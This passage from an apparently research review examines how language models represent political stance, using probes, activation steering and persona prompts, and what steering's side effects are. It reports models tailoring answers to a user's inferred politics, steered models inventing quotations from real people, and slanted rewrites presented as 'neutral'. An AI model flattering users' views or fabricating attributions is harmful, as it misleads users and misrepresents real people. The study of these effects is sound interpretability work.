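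The assistant's emotion during its own turn had almost the same direction as the human's emotion during the human's turn. The directions for the other party's emotions were nearly at right angles to these. The pattern was the same when the researchers replaced the human and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2". The model seems to represent the emotions of whoever is speaking and of the other speaker, with no directions specific to the user or the assistant.

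If politics works the same way, the assistant's views in an ordinary answer lie along the same "current speaker" direction as Warren's views in a quotation, and the user's views lie along another. This would explain why the lawmaker probes also work on the model's essays. The default stance would be the value on the shared direction when the prompt assigns no role. But politics may well differ from emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion directions mostly track what matters at the current point in the text, whereas a political leaning would have to persist across conversations.

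Playing a role can also change what a model writes without changing much of what it represents as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Charles Darwin. They scored statements with a probe trained to tell true statements from false ones, scaled so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one 1. After the model was fine-tuned on 300 answers in character, false claims the figure would have believed scored only 0.05 higher. After a more intensive method, which trains the model on a written description of the figure's character and worldview, they scored 0.12 higher.

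The role did affect the scores, because false claims that the figure would have accepted scored higher than those the figure would have rejected. The results are good evidence that what a model says in a role can differ from its internal assessment of the facts. But the method can't reveal a model's default position on whether the state should own the railways, since neither answer is true or false in the way a claim about physics is.

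In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied the default character more directly. They had three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles, averaged the activations for each role, and found the main axes along which the roles differed. The most important axis ran from dramatic or fantastical roles, such as a bard or a ghost, to professional ones, such as a reviewer or a consultant. The default assistant was almost at the professional end of this axis, but closer to the middle of the next nine.

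The roles most similar to the default assistant included a generalist and an interpreter, and in Qwen 3 32B also a facilitator and a moderator. A zealot was among the least similar in Gemma and Llama. These comparisons describe an even-handed manner, but an assistant with that manner can still give left-leaning answers, and Lu and colleagues didn't measure its politics. In two of the models, the second line ran from "collective" to "individual", but it separated hives and swarms from teenagers and amateurs, so it isn't obviously about economics. Adding members of Congress to the list of roles would show where the default assistant falls among them.

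### Whether answers follow the user's politics

Tam describes partisan bias as a property of "how these models encode information about their users" and concludes that models tailor their output to a user's inferred party. Tam's experiments, which use lawmakers' tweets and steered completions, don't test this because none involves a conversation with a partisan user. Supporting the conclusion would require showing that models represent a user's politics along the same direction, and that the shift without steering is large enough to change the answer.

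The idea that a chatbot has an internal model of its user comes partly from *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). It used linear probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat-13B, then shifted activations along the probes' directions to test the effect on answers. The probes used for steering were 91% to 96% accurate, but *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that a classifier using only the wording of the conversations, with no language model, outperformed all of them. The high accuracies therefore don't establish that the model represents its user, though it may. A probe for the user's politics would face the same problem, because wording such as "illegal immigrants" is already a strong clue to a user's views.

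The steering evidence has a similar weakness. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) steered models along directions linked to the models' assumptions to change sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The paper cautions that these directions may capture features of the language that correlate with those assumptions.

Much better evidence shows that models change their answers based on what users reveal about themselves. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave models short biographies of the user before asking survey questions. Answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 points on a five-point scale for Claude Haiku 5.5 and by 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B, with six other models in between. The user's race, gender, age and education had little effect, so the models responded mainly to the explicit political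 label. However, *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found that ChatGPT also tailored its answers to personas whose political orientation the researchers never stated.

Inferring a user's politics is separate from agreeing with the user. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations with six AI systems. Scripted users revealed their views over several turns, then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" Later, they asked the system to place them on a political scale. On the three topics where users' views covered the full range, every system put the users in the right order.

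On abortion, the systems used this information very differently. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), GPT-5.5's answers averaged 8.40 for strongly liberal users and 4.82 for strongly conservative ones. Gemma 4 31B declined to take a position in all 900 answers. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and about 3% of those to everyone else. Gemma could evidently adapt to users, since it readily agreed with them about pineapple on pizza.

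These results still don't show that a model infers a user's general politics and then acts on that inference. The users had stated their views on abortion, so a model could have just agreed with those views. Timoneda also asked about gun control, which the users hadn't mentioned, and only Grok 4.3 adapted its answers to the user. But this question came after the systems had placed the user on the political scale, so Grok's written estimate may have influenced its answer.

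In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of a user's political identity from that of the user's opinion. They gave 13 models a description of the user's political type, a stated opinion, both or neither. They rated each response from −10 (left) to 10 (right) and measured how much further right the responses shifted with right-wing cues than with left-wing ones. For Llama 3.3 70B, the difference was 4.6 points for identity and 10.3 for opinion. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15.8 for identity and −5.2 for opinion, so Kimi's responses moved away from the stated opinion. Across the 13 models, those more sensitive to identity tended to be less sensitive to opinion (a Spearman correlation of −0.76).

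Fu and colleagues also told five of the models to play a political persona. The persona accounted for 11% to 25% of the variation in the models' positions, but at most 1.3% of the variation in how far they moved from their baseline. This suggests that the model's role and the user's politics have largely separate effects. The separation isn't perfect, because some models may have treated the description of the user as a persona to play. Several models moved less for the most right-wing type than for a milder one, apparently because they commented on that group instead of speaking as a member of it.

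*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that a model may infer who would ask it a political questionnaire and adapt its answers to that person. All six models it tested leaned left when the prompt didn't describe the asker, and Timoneda reports that they became less liberal when the asker was a conservative Republican. When the asker is anonymous, a left-leaning result could therefore reflect both the model's own lean and its guess about the asker.

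### An experiment to separate the four

A decisive experiment would keep the topic fixed and vary the other parts of the prompt independently. Each prompt could contain a passage about taxes by a left-wing or right-wing author, a user who has revealed left-wing or right-wing views on another issue, and an instruction to play a left-wing or right-wing role. That gives eight combinations, which should occur equally often. The activation just before the answer can then be written as

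*h* = *m* + *A***a** + *U***u** + *R***r** + remainder

Here *m* is the average activation, and *A*, *U* and *R* are −1 for left and 1 for right. The vectors **a**, **u** and **r** are the effects of the author, the user and the role. Because the design is balanced, subtracting the average activation for left-wing users from the average for right-wing users cancels the author and role terms and leaves 2**u**. Doing the same for authors and roles gives 2**a** and 2**r**. Fu and colleagues ran an experiment with a similar structure but measured only the models' text.

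The next step is to test whether each vector also sorts the prompts by the other two labels. If **r** and **a** sort each other's labels but neither sorts the prompts by user, the model probably has one direction for the views being expressed and another for the listener's. Researchers should measure at several points in the conversation, since the emotion study found that directions depend on whose turn it is. The issues that reveal the user's politics should differ between training and testing, and the result should be compared with that of a classifier given only the words.

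The user's politics must also vary separately from the position the user defends. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) had left-wing users defend conservative positions and right-wing users defend progressive ones. The user's orientation still affected the models' responses, although some of the difference may have come from the characteristic arguments each side used.

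To find the assistant's own stance, researchers would remove the role and the passage, test several kinds of users whose politics are not stated, and ask the model to choose between opposing statements. They would then check whether the activation's score along **r** predicts those choices, including on issues where the model takes the right-leaning side. Finally, they would ablate **r**. If the default answers changed but the model could still rank Warren to the left of Joe Manchin, **r** would be involved in the model's own stance and not only in its knowledge of politicians. If the model could no longer rank them either, **r** would carry political information that the model uses for both.

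## Steering experiments and how far stance moved

Probes show that political information is present in a model's activations. To test whether that information can affect what the model writes, researchers change the activations and look at the resulting text.

### Pushing attention heads along the lawmaker probes

Kim and colleagues used the weights of their lawmaker probes as steering vectors. While the model was writing, they replaced the output *x* of each chosen attention head with

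*x* + *α* × *σ* × *θ*

Here *θ* is the head's list of probe weights, and *σ* is the standard deviation of its activations, so heads that vary more get a larger push. The strength *α* is negative for a liberal push and positive for a conservative one. The researchers applied the push at every generated token, in the heads that had best predicted lawmakers' scores.

The researchers prompted three models for statements on nine contested issues, ranging from abortion and immigration to free speech and trust in science. They tested seven steering strengths from −30 to 30 and steered six different numbers of attention heads, from 16 to 96. One statement for each combination made 1,134 in total, and GPT-4o rated the politics of each on a seven-point scale.

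The instructions to GPT-4o define 1 on this scale as strongly conservative and 7 as strongly liberal, but the paper's figures and main text treat low scores as liberal. The researchers evidently reversed the scores before plotting them, although they don't mention it. The printed examples confirm that positive steering strengths made the text more conservative and negative ones made it more liberal. At a strength of 20, Llama-2 wrote that immigration policy should not follow "the principles of socialism or globalism", and at −20 it wrote about "the struggle for immigrant rights".

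With 64 or more attention heads steered, the correlation between steering strength and rated slant was 0.607 for Llama-2, 0.396 for Mistral and 0.381 for Vicuna. Steering fewer heads had less effect. Squaring the correlations shows that steering strength accounts for about 37% of the variation in Llama-2's ratings and about 15% in Mistral's and Vicuna's. Some of the remaining variation comes from differences between issues, because a model can start further left on climate change than on immigration.

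A correlation doesn't measure how far the text moved. In the paper's plot, the average ratings stay between roughly 1.5 and 5.5, where 4 is neutral and 5 is slightly conservative. Steering could therefore make the models, which started on the liberal side, very liberal but only mildly conservative on average. A mild average can also hide contradictions within a statement. At a steering strength of 20, Llama-2's statement on same-sex marriage begins by supporting everyone's right to marry regardless of gender, then defines marriage as "between a man and a woman".

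Steering had a positive effect on all nine issues. It was most reliable for immigration and abortion, and least reliable for trust in science and free speech. Kim and colleagues suggest that people hold a wider range of positions on immigration and abortion.

Three Democrats, four independents and three Republicans rated 21 of Llama-2's essays as a check on GPT-4o's ratings. GPT-4o agreed very well with the average human rating, with an intraclass correlation of 0.91. This measure is lower if one rater consistently scores higher than another. However, the sample was small and included no essays by Mistral or Vicuna.

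### New events, late layers and broken text

A model might have memorised what liberals and conservatives say about abortion, so Kim and colleagues tested steering on two events that happened after Llama-2's training data ends: the ADVANCE Act, a US law promoting nuclear energy, and the 2023 United Auto Workers strike. They gave the model a neutral list of facts about each event and steered it as before. The correlation between steering strength and slant was 0.479 for the law and 0.470 for the strike.

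With 21 essays per event, the true correlations could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.75. The essays themselves are more convincing evidence. The model supported the nuclear law whether it was steered left or right, but it wrote about climate and marginalised communities when steered left, and about dependence on Russia and China when steered right. The events were new to the model, but arguments about unions and energy were not, so the result shows that a steered model can apply familiar politics to unfamiliar facts.

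The effect of steering also depended on the layer. In Llama-2, steering heads below layer 22 gave a correlation of 0.540, compared with −0.022 for heads from layer 22 upward. Yet one of the model's ten most predictive heads is in layer 26, with a correlation of 0.840 with lawmakers' scores. Party and ideology are therefore easy to read from layers where steering has no measurable effect. One likely reason is that few layers remain to turn the change into different wording, which is also why Tam steered at layer 18. *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025), a study of two 7-billion-parameter models, similarly found that ideological signals were strongest in the middle layers and that very late layers mainly affected fluency.

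Steering too strongly makes the responses incoherent. For every model, GPT-4o judged fewer than 40% of the responses coherent when the steering strength went beyond 30 in either direction. At −50, Mistral's statement on abortion got stuck repeating the phrase "or are not able to work".

### Political Compass answers in five languages

In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) tested steering with a questionnaire instead of essays. They first gave the 62 Political Compass statements to seven models in 14 languages, with 11 phrasings of the surrounding question. The larger models in each family generally gave more left-wing and libertarian answers. The steering experiment covered only Llama-3.1-8B, so it can't show whether the larger models' stronger leaning would be harder to move.

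The researchers trained probes on 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts and chose the 256 of the model's 1,024 attention heads whose probes were most accurate. For each chosen head, they made a steering vector by subtracting one group's average activation from the other's and scaling the difference to length one. This may work better than steering with the probe weights, since a good probe can be a poor steering vector.

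The push was again the strength times the standard deviation *σ* times the vector, with a strength of 25. Here *σ* measures how much activations vary along the vector, so each head's activation moved 25 standard deviations along its political direction. If activations are roughly normally distributed, ordinary text would never produce such a value.

In English, the model's average position moved toward the intended side with all 11 phrasings. Gurgurov and colleagues then applied the English vectors to four other languages, without the alignment step that Nadeem and colleagues used. They report that the answers shifted there too, but many became unusable because the model refused or wrote something irrelevant.

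| Unusable answers out of 62 | Unsteered | Steered conservative | Steered liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |

The liberal position in Turkish is based on fewer than half of the statements, so it isn't comparable with a position based on all 62. The English and Slovenian results don't have this problem. At a strength of 30, steering in either direction lost more than half of the Romanian answers.

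### Judging bias, voting and rewriting

Asking a steered model for its opinion is the most direct test of a political vector. In a 2025 conference paper, Zhang applied Kim and colleagues' method to three other tasks, using Llama-2 7B, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-2.5 7B.

For the first task, GPT-4o-mini wrote 240 policy statements in the names of 40 members of Congress, and the steered models classified each statement as liberal or conservative. Llama-2 called most of the statements conservative when Zhang steered 32 of its attention heads to the left, and nearly all of them liberal when Zhang steered the same heads to the right.

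The table gives the correlation between the strength of the push and the average label. A negative value means that a push to the left produced more "conservative" labels. (The label coding stated in the paper would reverse these signs, but the table's caption and the text both support this reading.)

| Model | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
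| Llama-3.1 | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

Each figure comes from only seven averages, one for each strength, so a value near −1 indicates a steady trend, not necessarily a large one. Zhang explains the Llama-2 result by proposing that steering moves the model's own position, which makes everything else look biased toward the opposite side. Llama-3.1 mostly did the reverse, calling more statements liberal when steered left. Zhang suggests this model doesn't separate its own leaning from its judgement of bias.

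The model answers with a single word, "liberal" or "conservative", and steering might produce both patterns simply by making one of those words more likely, whatever the statement says. For example, American conservatives often use "liberal" as a criticism, so steering toward conservative language might make that word more likely. Replacing the labels with arbitrary letters, and varying which letter stands for which side, would help rule this out.

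In the voting task, Zhang asked each model whether it would most likely vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump "as a liberal" or "as a conservative". With the liberal persona, all three models overwhelmingly chose Biden at every steering strength. With the conservative persona, Llama-3.1 moved in the expected direction, Qwen hardly moved, and Llama-2 chose Biden more often when steered to the right.

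Zhang takes this as a sign that voting and political discourse lie along partly separate dimensions. But a model of any leaning should predict that a liberal would vote for Biden, so the liberal persona's resistance to steering may only mean that the model kept answering correctly. Llama-2's reversal is harder to explain that way.

In the last task, Llama-2 was prompted to rewrite the 240 statements neutrally while 32 of its heads were steered. GPT-5 rated the rewrites as further left at a steering strength of −30 and further right at 30. In one example about transgender rights in schools, steering left added a reference to "systemic oppression", while steering right produced a weaker shift in emphasis and then incoherent text. Every answer began with "Here's a neutral version of the text", so the slanted rewrites were labelled as neutral.

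### Steering as a shift in prior odds

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) start from Bayes' rule to predict how a model's behaviour should change with steering strength. Under this rule, the odds of a hypothesis after seeing evidence equal its prior odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is under that hypothesis than under the alternative. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum.

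In this account, the hypothesis is that the text comes from a certain kind of character. Examples in the prompt act as evidence for that character, while steering changes the prior odds by adding a fixed amount whatever the prompt says. The full formula is

log odds = *b* + *a* × *m* + *g* × *N*^(1 − *d*)

where *b* is the starting point, *m* the steering strength and *N* the number of examples. The researchers fit *a*, *b*, *g* and *d* to the model's behaviour. The exponent makes each new example count for less than the one before.

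Log odds rise in a straight line with steering strength, but probabilities don't, because they can't go below 0 or above 1. The predicted dose-response curve is therefore S-shaped. Suppose a model takes the conservative side of a question 5% of the time, and each unit of strength adds 1 to the log odds:

| Strength | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative answers | 5% | 13% | 28% | 51% | 74% | 89% | 96% |

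The first unit of steering adds 8 percentage points and the third adds 23, although the units are the same size. The model could therefore look almost impossible to steer in a test that uses weak steering and easy to steer in one that uses slightly more.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, with yes-or-no questions about whether the model would make a given statement. The statements represented personas such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist, and the prompts contained up to 128 example answers. The predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 at steering strengths left out of the fitting. The formula also predicted well how many examples it would take for the model to switch to the persona at each strength.

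The theoretical study *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) also derives an S-shaped rise for the target concept. It predicts that other concepts either return to their original probability or become less likely. The theory describes a simplified model, as *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) notes.

The prior-odds account covers only choices between two options, and it fits averages over many questions better than individual answers. It also fails at large steering strengths, where the steered activations no longer resemble those the model normally computes. Steering had no clear effect in some models, such as Phi-4-mini.

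None of these tests concerned politics, but the account could explain some of the political results. If a model almost never argues against trusting science, the same push will change fewer of its answers on that issue than on immigration, even if it shifts the log odds equally. The liberal voter in Zhang's experiment could be an extreme case. If the words "as a liberal" raise the probability of choosing Biden to 99.9%, a push that subtracts 3 from the log odds lowers it only to 98%, whereas the same push would lower a probability of 50% to 5%.

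Kim and colleagues' essay results can't confirm the S-shaped curve. They report that slant rises steadily as steering strength goes from −30 to 30, which could be the middle of such a curve, but outside that range the text becomes incoherent before any levelling off could show.

### Steering compared with a persona prompt

Telling a model to answer as a socialist or a conservative can change its politics without access to its activations. Kim et al. and Gurgurov et al. compared their steered text only with unsteered text, so their results don't show whether steering moves a model further than a one-sentence instruction would. Zhang's voting experiment used both methods together, and for the liberal persona the instruction had much more influence than the steering.

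Persona prompts strongly affect how models answer political questionnaires. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) found that right-wing authoritarian personas moved every tested model in the intended direction on the Political Compass. Left-wing libertarian personas moved all models with at least 70 billion parameters as intended, but some smaller models became more libertarian without moving clearly left on economics.

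In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, models prompted with an authoritarian left-wing persona followed the left-wing part much more reliably than the authoritarian part. More detailed persona descriptions helped only models with at least 8 billion parameters. Steering might help with combinations like this that prompting doesn't produce well, but it would need separate vectors for economic and social views.

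The best evidence directly comparing steering with prompting comes from character traits outside politics. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compared the two at the same level of coherence. Adding a simple difference-of-averages vector at one layer worked much less well than a prompt. The best steering method, which steers every layer and calculates a separate strength for each activation, beat prompting in all three models on one dataset and in three of four models on another benchmark. So the simple vectors in the political studies probably understate what steering can do.

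*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) also compared prompting and steering, on 50 behaviours that included imitating public figures. But it prompted GPT-4 and steered the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, so any difference in results could come from the models instead of the methods.

### Steering with a single neuron

Some researchers change far fewer numbers. A neuron is one number computed inside a layer's feed-forward part, and Qwen3.5-4B, a small Alibaba model, has 9,216 of them in each of its 32 layers. In November 2026, Chawla and Dhiman reported in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* that changing one neuron could steer the model's "stance", meaning its interpersonal warmth or distance. They did not study political stance, but their controls would be useful in political studies.

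They wrote eight pairs of replies to text messages, one guarded and one eager, and looked for neurons whose activity differed most between the two kinds. After trying several candidates, they chose a neuron in layer 9. They measured steering strength as a fraction of the residual stream vector's typical length, so a strength of 0.3 adds a vector 30% as long.

Three language models rated each reply's distance on a scale of 1 to 5 without being told which replies came from the steered model. Unsteered replies averaged between 1.1 and 1.2, depending on the rater. Steering the chosen neuron at a dose of 0.3 raised the averages to between 2.6 and 3.0. Steering three random neurons in the same layer by the same amount gave averages of 1.2 to 2.0.

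The random neurons are the most valuable part of the design because they show how much of the change any push of that size would cause. In a blind comparison, a human reviewer found many pairs of replies equally distant, but judged the chosen neuron's reply more distant when they noticed a difference. In a separate test, the effect stopped growing at a dose of 0.5 and the replies became vaguer. Chawla and Dhiman didn't compare steering the neuron with instructing the model to be distant.

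Kim and colleagues don't report an equivalent test with random directions. Their design partly makes up for this, because steering in opposite directions had opposite effects, which general damage to the model would be unlikely to produce. The late-layer heads also serve as a partial control. Lack of blinding is less of a concern in their study, because GPT-4o saw only the essay it was rating, not the steering strength.

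*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* identified some neurons linked to political stance in general and others linked to single topics. Patching the general neurons moved Llama-3.1-8B to the right across topics, which is better evidence of a shared political component than a change on one issue would be. Patching the topic-specific neurons mostly changed the model's stance on that topic, with small shifts on others.

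### From a successful push to normal use

Successful steering shows that changing the model's activations along a direction is enough to move its output, but not that the model normally uses that direction. Large changes are even weaker evidence of this, because a value 25 standard deviations from normal may produce conservative text through computations that no ordinary prompt would trigger.

A direction that predicts a model's behaviour well does not necessarily steer that behaviour as expected. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared the weights of sparse autoencoder features in a statistical model of behaviour with the effects of small pushes along those features. The effect had the opposite sign to the weight in 21% to 50% of cases, depending on the setting. Zhang's reversals with Llama-2 and Llama-3.1 are a political example of the same problem.

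Persona prompts could help show whether a model normally uses a political direction. Researchers would first measure how far the instruction "answer as a conservative" moves the activations along that direction, then push an uninstructed model's activations by the same amount. If the text became about as conservative as it does with the instruction, a shift of the size the instruction causes would be enough to change the stance. They would then give the instruction but hold the activations along the direction at their uninstructed value. If the text no longer became conservative, the instruction must normally work through that direction. If it still did, the model has another route to conservative text. This may be the case in Tam's experiment, where the text still opposed Medicare for All after the partisan direction was removed.

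## Side effects of steering

The completions of "Medicare for All would" come from a larger experiment in which steering a model along the party direction also changed its tone and made it invent quotations. Other researchers have changed a model's political answers using vectors with no obvious connection to politics.

### Reversed stances, new registers and invented quotations

Tam used 150 prompts that could plausibly continue in either party's favour, on issues such as health care, taxes and affirmative action. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct completed them with its activations pushed to the left, with them pushed to the right, and with the party direction removed. Tam made all the changes at layer 18, along the direction the probe had learned from congressional tweets. The pushes were 15% to 30% as long as the activation.

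Tam describes three patterns in the results: the model reversed its stance, changed its register (the tone and style of its argument), or attributed invented statements to real people. The table summarises the five political prompts that the paper uses as examples.

| Prompt | Pushed left | Pushed right | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare for All would | Praises universal coverage | Calls it "a nightmare for taxpayers" | Opposes it |
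| Raising the minimum wage to $15 would | Benefits 41 million workers | Costs the average family $1,200 a year | Lists benefits and costs |
| Repealing Obamacare would | Opposes repeal | Opposes repeal | Opposes repeal |
| Packing the Supreme Court would be | Obama calls it a "grave threat" | "a power grab by Trump", then a defence of adding justices | "a disaster for American democracy" |
| Bernie Sanders represents | "a champion of the working class" | "the radical left" | Plain biography |

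The Medicare row used a push of 15%, the weakest in the experiment. The rightward completion attributes its argument to Mo Brooks, a former Republican congressman from Alabama. It says he predicted "a massive tax increase on hardworking Americans" of 20% to 30%, but Tam could find no such statement.

The row has no unsteered completion for comparison. Tam's follow-up paper gives one for the same model and prompt, a neutral description that begins "Medicare for All is a proposed healthcare reform". By that comparison, removing the party direction made the text more partisan. But the two experiments may have presented the prompt differently. The unsteered completion restates the topic in a complete sentence, as an assistant would, while the steered texts start mid-sentence, like the continuation of a web page. The base model's continuation also opposed Medicare for All. Some of the slant in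 the steered texts might therefore come from the model imitating web pages.

The Obamacare row is one example of a changed register. Steering left and steering right both produced text opposing repeal of the 2010 health insurance law. The leftward text quoted the Democratic senator Harry Reid. The rightward text cited the American Cancer Society and two other medical associations, but it isn't recognisably conservative.

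Across the 150 prompts, the texts steered left attributed invented statements to Anthony Fauci and Senator Debbie Stabenow, among others, and the texts steered right attributed them to the physician Marc Siegel. Tam argues that the party direction contains enough information to match speakers to sides. Yet with the direction removed, the model still gave the court-packing text a byline with the commentator Jonathan Turley's name, a date and a time. The direction may therefore influence whom the model names without causing it to invent sources.

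### What a blind count would add

These are selected outputs, and even among them only three of the five rows clearly shift in the labeled direction. The Obamacare row keeps the same stance throughout. In the court-packing row, the leftward text opposes adding justices and the rightward text defends it, which reverses the parties' usual positions. Tam later acknowledged that steering sometimes had the opposite of the expected effect, but didn't say how often.

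Reversals are common in steering research. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven had the intended effect on average, but often had the opposite effect on individual examples. The way Tam set the steering strength may also have contributed. Tam describes the strength as proportional to the activation's existing score on the party direction. If the calculation kept that score's sign, a push meant to go right would go left whenever the activation started on the Democratic side.

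A blind count would show how often each pattern occurs. Raters would see the two steered completions of each prompt in random order and pick the more conservative one. If steering did nothing, they would pick the one steered rightward about 75 times out of 150, with a standard deviation of about 6. Picking it 100 times would be clear evidence of an effect, but one far from uniform across prompts. Including unsteered completions, and completions steered along random directions, would show how often the model invents quotations without political steering.

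### Prompts with no overt politics

Tam also steered five prompts that don't mention politics, all at 15%. When asked what the American Dream means today, the model described a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates on how the ideal had justified the brutal treatment of people of color if steered left, and introduced an episode of *The Federalist Radio Hour* about a book on liberty and national unity if steered right. When asked where to move, it recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle if steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa if steered right.

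The answers about the biggest challenge facing young people also differed, but the difference was harder to classify as left or right. The answer steered left mentioned climate change and economic uncertainty, while the one steered right mentioned affordable housing and jobs that pay a living wage. The answers about which car to buy and how to power a home showed no political shift, and the car answer steered right recommended a Tesla and a Prius.

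Tam concludes that the partisan direction activates selectively on culturally loaded topics. However, Tam steered the model on all five prompts, so any selectivity must come from how later layers responded. That is plausible, since a list of heating fuels leaves little room for one party's language. But five prompts are too few to establish a pattern, and two answers about where to move might name different cities even without steering.

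### Uneven results from removing the direction

Removing the party direction gave a neutral biography of Sanders and a balanced text on the minimum wage, but left a slant in the other three rows. Tam offers three explanations, which could all be true:

- The model may lean left because of its training text or its human raters, with the lean spread throughout its weights instead of lying along one direction.
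- Partisanship may occupy several dimensions, of which the probe found only one.
- Later layers may rebuild the partisan signal from copies stored elsewhere.

The first explanation fits the Obamacare text but not the Medicare one, which is conservative. Tam also counts the court-packing text as left-leaning, although the printed version calls the idea a disaster, which is the usual Republican view. The third explanation would be easy to test by measuring the party score again in later layers.

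A party score of zero may also not be neutral. In Tam's follow-up, the model's balanced answers had an average score of 0.169. Setting the score to zero therefore moves a typical activation toward the Democratic side by about the difference between the two parties' average tweet scores (0.166). Setting the score to the model's usual average would remove the differences between prompts without causing this shift.

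### When an emotion vector changes policy answers

Vectors built for other purposes can also change political answers. In the 2026 conference paper *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues steered three models with emotion vectors and gave them the Wahl-O-Mat, Germany's official voting-advice questionnaire. Users agree, disagree or stay neutral on policy statements, and the tool ranks the parties by how closely their official positions match the user's answers (*Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models*, 2024).

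In Mistral-7B, steering toward positive emotions moved answers to the left, and steering toward negative ones moved them to the right. The ranking of parties stayed the same in all 84 steered conditions. Hollbeck and colleagues conclude that the bias affects concrete policy questions but not partisan identity.

The ranking may have stayed stable partly because a ranking is a coarse measure. Suppose a model matches one party on 28 answers and another on 20. If steering moves three answers from the first party's position to the second's, the totals become 25 and 23, and the order stays the same. The policy shift also needs checking, because a cheerful model might just agree more often, which would look like a move to the left if more of the statements expressed left-wing positions than right-wing ones.

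The result also comes from only one model, because Qwen-2.5-7B's answers were fixed on 89% of the statements and Gemma-2-9B's on 95%. As a comparison, the researchers steered Mistral between duty-based and outcome-based moral reasoning. This changed its moral reasoning but did not change its results on either of two political tests, so not every meaningful vector changes a model's political answers.

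In *A Mechanistic Audit of LLM Policy Decision-Making under Concept Injection*, vectors for themes irrelevant to policymaking reversed a model's decisions in invented policy scenarios at least as often as vectors for relevant ethical concepts. A reversed decision is therefore weak evidence that a vector is about policy.

### A sycophancy direction that also reduced true agreement

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested whether a vector meant to stop a model from flattering its users does only that. The vector was the average activation when Llama-3-8B-Instruct disagreed with a user minus the average when it agreed. For each of 25 topics, the user stated one position in some conversations (e.g. "Cats are better than dogs") and the opposite in others ("Dogs are better than cats").

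Before steering, the model usually agreed with both positions on seven topics. Steering reduced this agreement by 89% from a starting rate of 93%. It also reduced agreement with well-established facts, such as that the Earth is round, by 14% from a starting rate of 96%. When the prompt was neutral instead of asking the model to act as a friend, even half-strength steering reduced agreement with the facts from 100% to 70%.

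The vector affected flattery much more than facts, and a random direction produced little of this difference. Still, the vector worked partly by making the model say no. The two kinds of agreement were distinguishable in the model's activations, but the vector overlapped with both about equally. According to Buchan, researchers can read this distinction from the activations but can't control it by adding a simple vector.

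Political questionnaires that ask for agreement are open to the same problem. Testing opposite statements on each issue would separate the two effects:

political shift = (change in agreement with the right-wing statement − change in agreement with the left-wing one) / 2

agreement shift = (change in agreement with the right-wing statement + change in agreement with the left-wing one) / 2

Suppose a model agrees 80% of the time that taxes on the rich should rise and 20% of the time that they should fall. Steering lowers the first figure to 60%. If the second rises to 40%, the model's answers have moved an average of 20 points to the right, and its average agreement hasn't changed. If the second falls to 10%, the answers have moved only 5 points to the right, and average agreement has dropped by 15 points. A test with only the first statement would give the same result in both cases.

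### Losses of fluency, accuracy and general ability

Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet was an early attempt to measure side effects systematically. Besides asking the steered model about abortion and immigration, the researchers tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects, and BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes. They varied each feature's strength from −20 to 20. For every feature, MMLU accuracy stayed fairly stable between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range.

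Features had unexpected effects even within the safe range. Turning up a feature for awareness of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. Turning up a "multiple perspectives" feature lowered age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%. Turning up a feature for political neutrality raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%. Anthropic interprets 50% as neutral, but someone looking only at the direction of change would call the feature conservative.

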